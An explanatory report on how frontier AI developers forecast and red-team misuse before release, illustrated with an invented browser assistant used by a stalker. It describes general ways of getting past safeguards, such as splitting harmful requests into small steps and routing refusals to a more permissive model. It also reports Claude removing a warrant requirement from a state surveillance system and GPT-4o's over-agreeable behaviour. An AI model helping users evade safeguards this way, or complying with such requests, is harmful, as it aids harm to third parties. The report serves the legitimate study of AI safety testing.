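# Whether frontier AI developers test each product for misuse before release, and who does the work

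## What the exercises are, and what counts as a product

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies say that before a release they work out how people could misuse the new system, then try to misuse it themselves. Misuse here means a person using an AI system to cause harm, for instance to write malware or plan a poisoning. Harm that a system causes against its user's wishes is a separate problem with its own tests.

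Most people in the field call this work red teaming, but they mean different things by it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six publicly documented exercises and found no agreement on what an exercise should cover, how to run it or how to judge whether it had worked. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) told NIST, the US standards agency, that practitioners had used the term for automated stress tests, risk-hunting by staff or outside experts, mass public contests and role-played attacks. The word "product" is used almost as loosely, so whether developers test each product for misuse depends a good deal on which exercise and which product is meant.

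### Four activities under one name

| Activity | Question it answers | What it leaves on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Who could cause a harm with this system, by what steps, and what would the system supply that they now lack? | A threat model: a written account of the actor, the steps and the missing piece |
| Capability evaluation | Can the model do the dangerous thing at all? | Test results, which companies summarise in a system card, the report they publish with a release |
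| Red teaming of safeguards | Can a determined person get past the refusals, filters and account checks? | A record of the attacks that worked, and an assessment of the risk that remains after the fixes |
| Monitoring after release | Who is misusing the system now, and how? | Records of flagged use, and incident reports |

Wren, an invented browser assistant, illustrates the differences. It reads the page the user has open, runs searches, fills in forms and works inside accounts where the user is already logged in. Its maker built it on a language model it had released some months earlier rather than training a new one. The system card published with that model reports tests of biological, chemical and cyber weapons knowledge.

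Threat modelling for Wren would start with a person, such as a man who wants to find a former partner who has moved away and blocked him. He has her name, some old photographs and a list of mutual friends, but no time to go through several hundred public posts, race results and club newsletters. Wren could do that in minutes. Ee and colleagues describe a threat model as a structured causal story that traces a broad risk to specific capabilities, actors and vulnerabilities. Testers can base their tasks on it, and other people can later challenge its written assumptions.

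*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) says that developers often leave the actor vague and proposes that they specify six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang drew up the list for weapons and cyberattacks. The stalker would rank near the bottom on most of these attributes, but he knows his victim's habits better than any outsider could and may keep trying for years. Developers would miss him if they considered only well-funded terrorist cells.

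The weapons tests in the system card are capability evaluations. Evaluators often run them with the safeguards removed, since users may later find a way around them. Zhang names three methods: automated assessments, expert red teaming and human uplift trials, which measure how much more people can do with the model than with the other tools available. In one exercise that Ee and colleagues describe, the research organisation RAND asked 14 cells of three researchers to plan a biological attack. Some cells had a language model and others had only the internet, and eight specialists judged the plans. A more mundane trial for Wren would recruit volunteers who agree to let testers look for them. The testers would count how many home addresses they found in an hour with Wren and how many with an ordinary search engine, a result that virology test scores don't predict.

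These categories overlap in practice. Ee and colleagues classify the RAND exercise as red teaming, although it mainly measured uplift, and Zhang treats expert red teaming as one way to evaluate capability. An exercise's label matters less than what its design allows testers to find out.

Red teaming can only test safeguards that exist. If the company trained Wren's model to refuse weapons requests but gave no thought to stalking, Wren will comply when the stalker asks, and a red team has no safeguard to break. If Wren does refuse, the testers would split the request into smaller ones, asking first about the mutual friends, then the running club, then the start times of its weekly races. Rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps can still defeat current safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-commissioned review of the science. Developers'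 safety frameworks are published rules that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under these frameworks, according to the review, companies usually evaluate capabilities first, then add protections, then analyse the remaining risk, often using red-teaming results.

Monitoring begins once the public has the product. Developers can scan conversations for signs of abuse and close accounts, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that some forms of misuse are hard to detect. Stalking is probably one of them. An estranged cousin, a debt collector and a stalker could all type the same request, and the victim, who is not a customer, may never learn that Wren was involved. If the case does surface, it could lead to an incident report, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggests should record the dates, the people affected,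 the models involved and how the company could have avoided the incident. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can run a private copy, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

Wren's maker could have carried out all four activities for weapons and none for stalking. That gap is plausible because safety frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery among the prominent harms that get less emphasis.

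### The units that "each product" could refer to

A product is what people use, and it usually contains much more than the model, which is the trained system. The UK government lists moderation filters, smaller models, the user interface, and plug-ins for web browsing or running code. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, separate red teaming of the model from red teaming of the whole system, and argue that current practice focuses far too much on the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) makes a similar case from computer security, where specialists have tested whole systems for decades but work mostly apart from the people who test AI. Testing only the model under Wren could show that it advises a stalker, but not that Wren can open his social media account and read what the victim's friends have shared with him.

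A new model is the easiest product to recognise because the developer names it, announces it and often publishes a system card. An updated model is harder to recognise because the developer may keep the same name even though further training has changed the model's behaviour. The UK government suggested a fresh risk assessment after fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or any other substantial change that could make a model more dangerous, but under a voluntary scheme the developer decides which changes are substantial.

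A new feature can change the risk without changing the model. Suppose Wren becomes able to repeat a task on a schedule. A man who could already use it to look up his former partner could now have it check for new information about her every morning. The UK document lists access to tools or plug-ins as a possible trigger for reassessment, which would cover some features like this.

A product can also be a whole application, such as a chatbot, a video app or Wren itself. The company that sells it may not have trained the model, in which case it knows the customers but relies on the developer to know the model's weaknesses. The UK document proposes that developers require sellers to evaluate the model in its context of use, and that sellers receive the information they need to do so.

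A promise to test models before release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, because that model never has a public release. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that such a model can still do harm if somebody steals it or during internal use. An employee could also misuse it. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks.

A company could thus test every new model carefully and still ship many features and applications that nobody examined for misuse. It could truthfully say that it tests its models, but not that it tests each product.

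### From war games to the Seoul commitments

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy, according to Majumdar and colleagues. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for players who modelled Soviet behaviour. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators imitate attackers against classified systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed the same practice for AI and reported that systematic stress-testing of real AI systems had only just begun. The term's meaning remains unsettled, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls it "fuzzy".

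In its first well-known attempt to deal with misuse before a release, OpenAI held the model back. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote convincing fake news, but withheld the full version of 1.5 billion parameters. In May it switched to a staged release, with larger versions at intervals, and in November it published the whole model. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some researchers thought the caution was wise and others thought it was a publicity stunt. The feared harms did not appear, but that is weak evidence that the staging worked, because other people had built comparable models by then. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staging was of little use for that reason, but said it might set a precedent. Afterwards, companies mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them, until Anthropic held back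 Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its hacking ability.

Testing before release became a public promise in July 2023, when seven companies signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They committed to internal and external red teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope", with attention to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and societal risks. The commitment covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so a company whose new model trailed a rival's had no obligation under that clause. Eight more companies joined in September under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which instead covered models more powerful overall than the signatory's own most advanced model. Wren is a new product on an old model, so on a plain reading it falls outside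 both versions, although the heading of the red-teaming commitment includes the words "models or systems" and a generous company could read it more widely. Between the two signings, leading developers also provided their language models for what Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called the first public event of its kind, at the hacker conference DEF CON. About 2,200 people took part, with 50 minutes each.

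Sixteen organisations, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati developers, signed the next set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In AGORA's copy, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is broader than the White House texts in two respects. It applies to "models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced models, whereas the White House texts applied only to models that surpassed them, and it commits signatories to assess risk before deployment in light of "foreseeable use and misuse". Stalking someone with the help of a browser assistant is a foreseeable misuse. But the red-teaming clause mentions only "severe and novel threats", and the safety frameworks that signatories promised to publish also concern severe risks, so a company could leave stalking out of both and argue that it had met its commitments.

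### What each kind of evidence can prove

Neither set of promises included independent inspection, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies. A system card, or a progress report such as OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), shows what a company is willing to state in public, which critics can hold it to later, but doesn't prove that the tests were good or that the company reported all of them. Selective reporting is a concern. The organisers in only three of the six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. In some of the other cases, the organisers judged the findings too sensitive to share.

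Outside studies can check these statements against a common standard, but many of them rely on the same documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for red teaming that covered every risk area in the commitment. A zero means that the search did not find enough public evidence, so the company may have done the work without disclosing it. The indicators also left room for judgement, and the two scorers initially agreed on about three quarters of the entries. For models and systems, the study looked at each company's flagship, so even a perfect score would not show whether the company had tested a Wren. Tests by outsiders with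 direct access to a system are stronger evidence, though only for the version and the harms they tested. Standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks did not exist when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published.

Some surveys ask individuals for their views, and others put questions to the companies. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a poll of experts from AI laboratories, academia and civil society, in which 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. This is good evidence of the respondents' opinions but no evidence of what laboratories do. *MIT Technology Review* questioned the companies a year after the first White House signing, and six of the seven original signatories replied. Such replies can fill gaps in the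 published record, but they are the companies' own accounts, and a refusal to answer could have many explanations.

Job advertisements are a more modest source but sometimes a more informative one. An advertisement shows that on a certain date a company wanted someone to do a certain task, and it often names the team and the skills required. It doesn't show whether anyone took the job or which products that person then examined.

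Leaks and press reports from unofficial sources can contradict the official version, which other kinds of evidence seldom do. Four developers agreed in November 2023 to open their systems to government testing before deployment. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A leaked document, if authentic, can establish what people inside a company knew or decided at one moment. But whoever leaks it chooses what to leave out, and a single missed test or angry memo is weak evidence of how a company treats its products in general.

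## How developers forecast misuse before they test

A company's safety framework is the main public account of what it expects people to do with its models. Companies use roughly the same method. Staff choose the kinds of harm to prepare for and write threat models for them. They then decide how capable a model would have to be to supply what an attacker now lacks, and pick a test that indicates when a model has reached that level. Omissions at the first step are the hardest to correct, because nobody writes a test for a harm that staff didn't list.

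### Choosing which harms to prepare for

OpenAI makes this choice in two documents, and the lists differ. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The newer document has four categories. Cyber offence means large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems. The weapons category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, which is mostly a separate problem from misuse.

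In the 2026 governance framework, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident to which a model materially contributes. The threshold in the 2025 Preparedness Framework is much higher, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning someone can trace a causal path from the capability to the harm. It must be measurable, so that testers can track it, and it must be severe. It must also be "net new", meaning the same person could not have done the same thing, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people feel the harm at once or nobody has a workable way to stop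 it.

The risk that a man uses Wren, the invented browser assistant, to find his former partner meets most of these criteria. The causal path is short, and testers can measure the risk by counting how many volunteers' addresses they find. A private detective could have found her in 2021, but only for a fee, and OpenAI's wording takes cost into account. Once the man knows where she lives, nobody can undo the disclosure. The risk doesn't meet the severity criterion, because he threatens one person and the threshold is thousands of people.

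When OpenAI applied the criteria in April 2025, three capabilities met them: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The company moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. It argued that the crucial knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get, so nobody can study the danger fully outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion from the framework. A year later, manipulation appeared in the governance framework, probably because OpenAI wrote that document to satisfy regulators. The company still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

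Companies differ in which risks their frameworks cover. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 developers and found that only Google DeepMind's covered all four of cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI's policy excluded manipulation in 2025, although both companies sell chatbots that can write the same propaganda.

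Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, maps the causal pathways that could lead to it, and lists the capabilities each pathway needs. One such outcome is the fully automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best security practice, including full patching and multi-factor login. This makes it fairly easy to choose a test, since testers can build such a network and see how far the model gets. The method doesn't help with outcomes that nobody at Meta has imagined. The descriptions of Google DeepMind and Meta apply to the versions of their documents that Stelling and colleagues read, and companies revise these documents often.

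Anthropic's harm framework of April 2025 covers ordinary harms as well as catastrophes. Staff consider five kinds of impact: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and effects on individual autonomy. The stalker's case would fall under at least three of them. But the framework has no thresholds, so staff can use it to identify stalking as a risk but not to decide how much help to a stalker would be too much. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic relies on a separate document with thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Policy.

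### From a novice to a test score

The standard example is a novice who wants to make an existing biological agent. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would include a biology graduate. The company divides the path to an attack into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and analysts can ask what would currently stop the novice at each stage.

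Much of the science is public, so the frameworks put more weight on expertise than on information. When an experiment fails, an experienced scientist can often work out why, while a graduate who has read the same papers may be stuck. The worry is that a model could help a novice past such problems by answering questions at any hour, as a patient expert would. OpenAI describes the worrying level of help as similar to talking directly with a specialist.

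OpenAI sets its threshold at the point where a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Counterfactual assistance means uplift, which OpenAI measures here against the tools available in 2021. The early date presumably keeps the baseline from rising each time a stronger model comes into common use.

The governance framework arranges such thresholds in tiers.

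| Tier | Cyber offence | Chemical and biological threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help that matches public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Removes the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking at scale, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target | Gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat |
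| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and runs a novel attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle with laboratory equipment and no human |

Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI also has tiers for loss of control, most of them provisional, but none for harmful manipulation.

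A lot depends on the boundary between tier 1 and tier 2, which is blurry. OpenAI's tier 1 examples for biology include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and the troubleshooting of common failures, while its tier 2 examples include help that leads to accurate and successful troubleshooting. Two careful assessors could place the same transcript in different tiers. Other companies' definitions are also vague. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

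No company can check the threshold directly, since that would mean helping novices make a weapon, so companies use stand-ins. OpenAI runs automated tests on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory processes, and it sets the warning scores in advance. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at the model's strongest settings. If the results are worrying or unclear, it can order a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming or a laboratory study. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

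A model that can't answer the questions in these proxy tests is unlikely to tutor a novice well, but a high score doesn't prove that a novice could turn the answers into working material. OpenAI acknowledges this in the governance framework, and it has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold merely because it could not rule out that a novice could do so.

### What happened when novices tried

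Hong and colleagues tested the assumption about novices more directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They recruited 153 novices for laboratory work, gave some of them language models and let the others use only the internet. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without. If the groups were about the same size, four people succeeded with models and five without.

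Nearly everyone in both groups failed in the laboratory, which suggests that a chatbot of that period could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist. The result also suggests that companies should be wary of reading much into a model's test scores, because a person can receive a correct answer and still fail to carry out the work.

The trial is less reassuring about small or medium effects, because with so few successes it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The participants used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Volunteers also have limited time to learn, while an attacker might practise for a year. The comparison group had today's internet, whereas OpenAI's threshold refers to the tools of 2021, so the trial and the threshold use slightly different baselines.

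It is still reasonable for a threat model to focus on novices. A forecast of this kind is a reason to investigate, and a company that waited for proof that novices could succeed would learn of the danger too late. But the trial weakens any claim that the models of mid-2025 had already removed the obstacle. A company that treats a model as High in biology is being cautious under uncertainty, so the label in its system card doesn't mean the company has found that novices can now make weapons.

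### What a severity line leaves out

Most people who suffer from the misuse of AI will never be part of an incident with 50 deaths. A fraudster may take a few thousand dollars from each victim. Harassment usually has one target, as does a fake sexual image of a classmate. Damage to mental health builds up slowly among unconnected people, and much of it isn't misuse because no one intends it. Each of these harms could be very large in total, but the governance framework's numerical threshold applies to a single incident, and the Preparedness Framework requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

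OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many risks below the severity line, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This is reasonable, because a team that must decide whether a model could help start an epidemic shouldn't spend its time on fake dating profiles. But the argument works only if somebody else at the company forecasts the smaller harms with comparable care, and the framework contains no thresholds that would let an outsider check.

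On persuasion, OpenAI gives more specific reasons. It bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigates accounts that do so, and argues that many of the remaining problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for marking where content came from. In the governance framework, OpenAI adds that monitoring after release often suits these risks better than testing a model beforehand. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but says it is "still in the early stages" of an approach to manipulation.

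The case for monitoring is fairly strong for influence operations. A partisan article is ordinary political speech, but it becomes part of a covert campaign if the customer publishes a hundred like it under invented names. Developers cannot detect that use by testing the model's writing.

The case for skipping tests is much weaker for sexual imagery, because testers can ask an image model to undress a person in a photograph at any time before launch and see what it produces. A company may have good reasons to handle such harms through its usage policy, but those are not reasons to skip the test. Harms of this size have caused serious trouble after release, as with OpenAI's over-agreeable version of GPT-4o and the sexualised images that people made with xAI's Grok.

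### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, read the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They scored each company on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. They published the relevant quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with its score can check the basis for it.

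Of the areas scored, risk identification is the closest to forecasting. The median score was 16%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, followed by Anthropic at 26%, Meta at 23%, and Google DeepMind and xAI at 22% each. G42, an Emirati developer, scored 17%, NVIDIA 14%, Magic 12%, Amazon 11%, and Microsoft, Naver and Cohere 7% each.

The percentages perhaps look worse than they should, because the standard describes what mature industries do after decades of accidents. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already achieved. A company that had adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 47% for risk identification, about three times the median.

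Nine of the 12 companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, and most don't explain why they left out the others. OpenAI and Meta do better than most by publishing criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither explains why the excluded risks don't meet those criteria. For persuasion, OpenAI says only that the risks don't meet its definition of severe harm or fit its criteria. Cohere said it rejected nuclear and radiological risks, and those from autonomous models, because it considered the research on them too immature.

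No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk not yet on its list, and all scored between 0 and 10% on this. None scored above 10% for using red teams' findings to update its risk models. So if a tester found the stalking problem while looking for something else, no framework would require the company to add it to its list. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and no company published estimates of probability and severity that would show how it ranks the risks it has identified.

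Developers can also easily change their thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the company left out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

The study has limits, which its authors acknowledge. They scored written commitments, so a careless company with a good document can score higher than a careful company with a thin one. They checked whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. The scores are also dated, because Anthropic replaced the assessed policy in February 2026 and OpenAI published its governance framework after that.

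### Forecasts against recorded misuse

Developers now publish enough about the abuse they detect for readers to roughly check their forecasts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the unauthorised copying of Anthropic's models. Only cyber operations, influence operations and biological misuse have obvious counterparts among OpenAI's four categories.

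Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they cannot show how common each kind of misuse is. Outsiders also can't verify most of them. The National quoted a user on X who complained that the media repeat the company's claims without asking meaningful questions. That complaint is partly fair for the biology cases, where Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries. Other parts have better support. For example, Anthropic points out that Microsoft had already published a report on the hotel-network attacks in one of the espionage cases.

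#### Biology

The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were all working scientists, several of them with state support, who wanted help with grant applications, experimental design and data analysis. One group of virologists reached Claude, Anthropic's model, through a platform that disguised their location. Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, and the company banned the accounts it could find, but the platform's operator returned within days.

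Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, since the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The details Anthropic published give reason for concern about the research but don't show that it was meant to produce a weapon.

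Anthropic designed its biological filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let through most of the work in two cases involving venoms and toxins. In a third case, a customer of an account reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic now argues that filters alone cannot sort good requests from bad ones in advanced biology, and that developers should offer the strongest capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

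The cases show that a threat model centred on beginners left a good deal of expert activity outside the safeguards. No novice appears in the report, but this doesn't mean that concern about novices was unfounded. A beginner who openly asks for help with murder probably gets a refusal and gives up, which may leave too little to write up as a case study.

They also show people using models from more than one company. When Claude would refuse a request, the virologists' platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise describes offenders who use different models at different stages of an operation. A developer that considers only what its own model adds will underestimate what such people can do, because they can combine the help they get from each model.

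#### Cyberattacks

The cyber forecasts were more accurate. OpenAI's tier 2 describes a model that removes the bottlenecks on attacking at scale, which is close to what Anthropic recorded. One group of criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it.

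Anthropic sees more danger in the speed and breadth that AI adds to every stage of an attack than in models that discover new software flaws, the main worry of many commentators. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so a company that focuses its forecasts on its next and strongest model may miss how people are misusing the ones it already sells.

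Forecasters may also need to revise how they describe the attacker. Zhang's list of attributes for a threat model begins with technical sophistication. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the patterns cast doubt on the traditional assumption that an attacker's sophistication indicates how dangerous they are. If a model supplies the skill, the attacker's prior skill is less useful for forecasting, and motive and persistence probably deserve more weight.

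#### Influence operations

OpenAI's latest threat report offers some support for the company's view that monitoring suits manipulation better than testing does. The report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently believed the work was genuine. OpenAI rated this campaign five on an impact scale, the second-highest level and higher than any campaign it had disrupted before, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

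Yet the Russian and Iranian operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they had it write reports on their activities for their superiors, and fake material made up a minority of the workload. They also tried to take credit for events they had not caused, so their claims of success should be treated with caution. OpenAI said that AI made the two groups faster and more fluent but that their methods largely resembled those of earlier operations, as Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reported. A test of how persuasively the model writes would have missed most of this, and it's hard to imagine any pre-release test that would flag a report to a superior.

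Monitoring was slow, though. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. CNA reports that the articles were published between July 2025 and October 2026. More than a year after the first article appeared, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts.

#### Surveillance, fraud and weapons

Harms that the severity thresholds exclude appear repeatedly in the companies' records. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic detected the misuse after the model's release and banned the account, but by then the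 system was finished, and the ban doesn't affect it because it runs on local models.

In another case, an app studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, so no single conversation revealed the deception. Anthropic doesn't report the losses. If 25,000 users had each lost $1,000, the total would have been $25 million, a fortieth of the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's governance framework. Even a scheme large enough to reach that threshold might be counted as many small incidents.

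OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. In August 2026 the company banned accounts belonging to a fraud operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance scams, fake investments and bogus police calls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT to lure*. Fraud is common and foreseeable, but the frameworks' lists omit it because of how the companies define severity.

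The omission of conventional weapons is different, because they can easily kill more than 50 people. Anthropic says this category of misuse is new since its previous report, in November 2025. It describes six cases, including a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop rocket guidance software. The people building weapons already had the expertise and the hardware, and they spread their work over many sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic has since built tests of how well its models can locate people from fragments of information and engineer drones to hit moving targets. It has also added filters for work on weapons and high-yield explosives.

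## How red teaming before a release is carried out

Red teaming before a release is usually a cycle in which testers attack the system, the developer fixes what they found, and the testers attack it again. Patricia Paskov, a specialist in testing standards, told NPR that this cycle can inform the decision to release (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The findings depend heavily on choices the developer makes before testing begins.

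### One exercise from brief to summary

Suppose Wren's maker had decided to test for stalking after all. Its usage policy bans tracking people without their consent, so a staff member writes a brief asking five testers to find out whether a person with no technical skill can use Wren to locate somebody who has cut off contact. The brief also has to define what counts as a failure. If only a full home address counts, the testers will ignore an answer that gives the time and place of the victim's weekly run.

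The testers then need a version of Wren to attack. An early version leaves more time for repairs, but the maker may retrain it before launch, making the results out of date. A near-final version, with the filters that customers will get, gives more relevant results but leaves less time to act on them. The testers also need Wren logged in to a social media account, because much of the danger comes from what it can read there.

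Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes testing with clear violations of the usage policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations, a mix that would suit Wren. For a clear violation, a tester asks where his former partner lives. For an ambiguous request, he says he wants her address so he can return her belongings. In a long conversation, he splits the request into smaller ones.

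The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, used a similar approach to study identity theft, romance scams and impersonation of chief executives. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers split requests for help with fraud into harmless-looking questions and compared the answers with ordinary web search results. Splitting the requests got more help from the models, although they gave little practical assistance with complex crime overall. Open-weight models gave substantially more once further training had removed their guardrails.

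Suppose the five testers record 400 conversations with Wren. Someone has to grade them all to find that it failed in 36, or 9%. Anthropic has its own models grade the responses and uses human review as a check. Wren's maker can then train the model to refuse the kinds of requests that led to failures, add a filter or change the product itself. Anthropic found in testing that its computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, the company added new detection methods and the option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

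After the repair, Wren fails in only one of the 36 conversations in which it had failed before. This is weak evidence that the repair works, because the maker used those conversations to make it. The testers therefore write 100 new attacks, and seven succeed, which suggests that the failure rate has fallen only slightly, from 9% to 7%. A system card that reported only the repeated attacks would show a 97% improvement. The testers also check that Wren will still help a woman find a lost school friend.

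### Policy vulnerability testing

Anthropic would probably cover a subject like stalking in what it calls policy vulnerability testing. Outside experts identify areas of concern, then write difficult prompts and compare the model's answers with the company's policies. Anthropic has worked with experts in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

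Specialists are useful because they know what real cases look like. Someone who has worked with stalking victims might suggest that the testers ask the model about the victim's sister or her child's school, which might not occur to an engineer.

Red teaming findings can lead to changes in the policy, the model's training or the systems that detect abuse. Anthropic's published example comes from the 2024 US election, when it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to find out when Claude might give outdated information. It then added a banner that sent users with election questions to sources such as TurboVote. The method evidently catches ordinary errors as well as abuse, since a voter who gets an outdated answer isn't misusing the model. Anthropic gives no failure rate from before or after the change, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was or how much the banner helped.

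### The ASL-3 safeguards tests

Anthropic published much more detail about its tests for misuse involving weapons. It applies a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to models for which it can't rule this out. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard.

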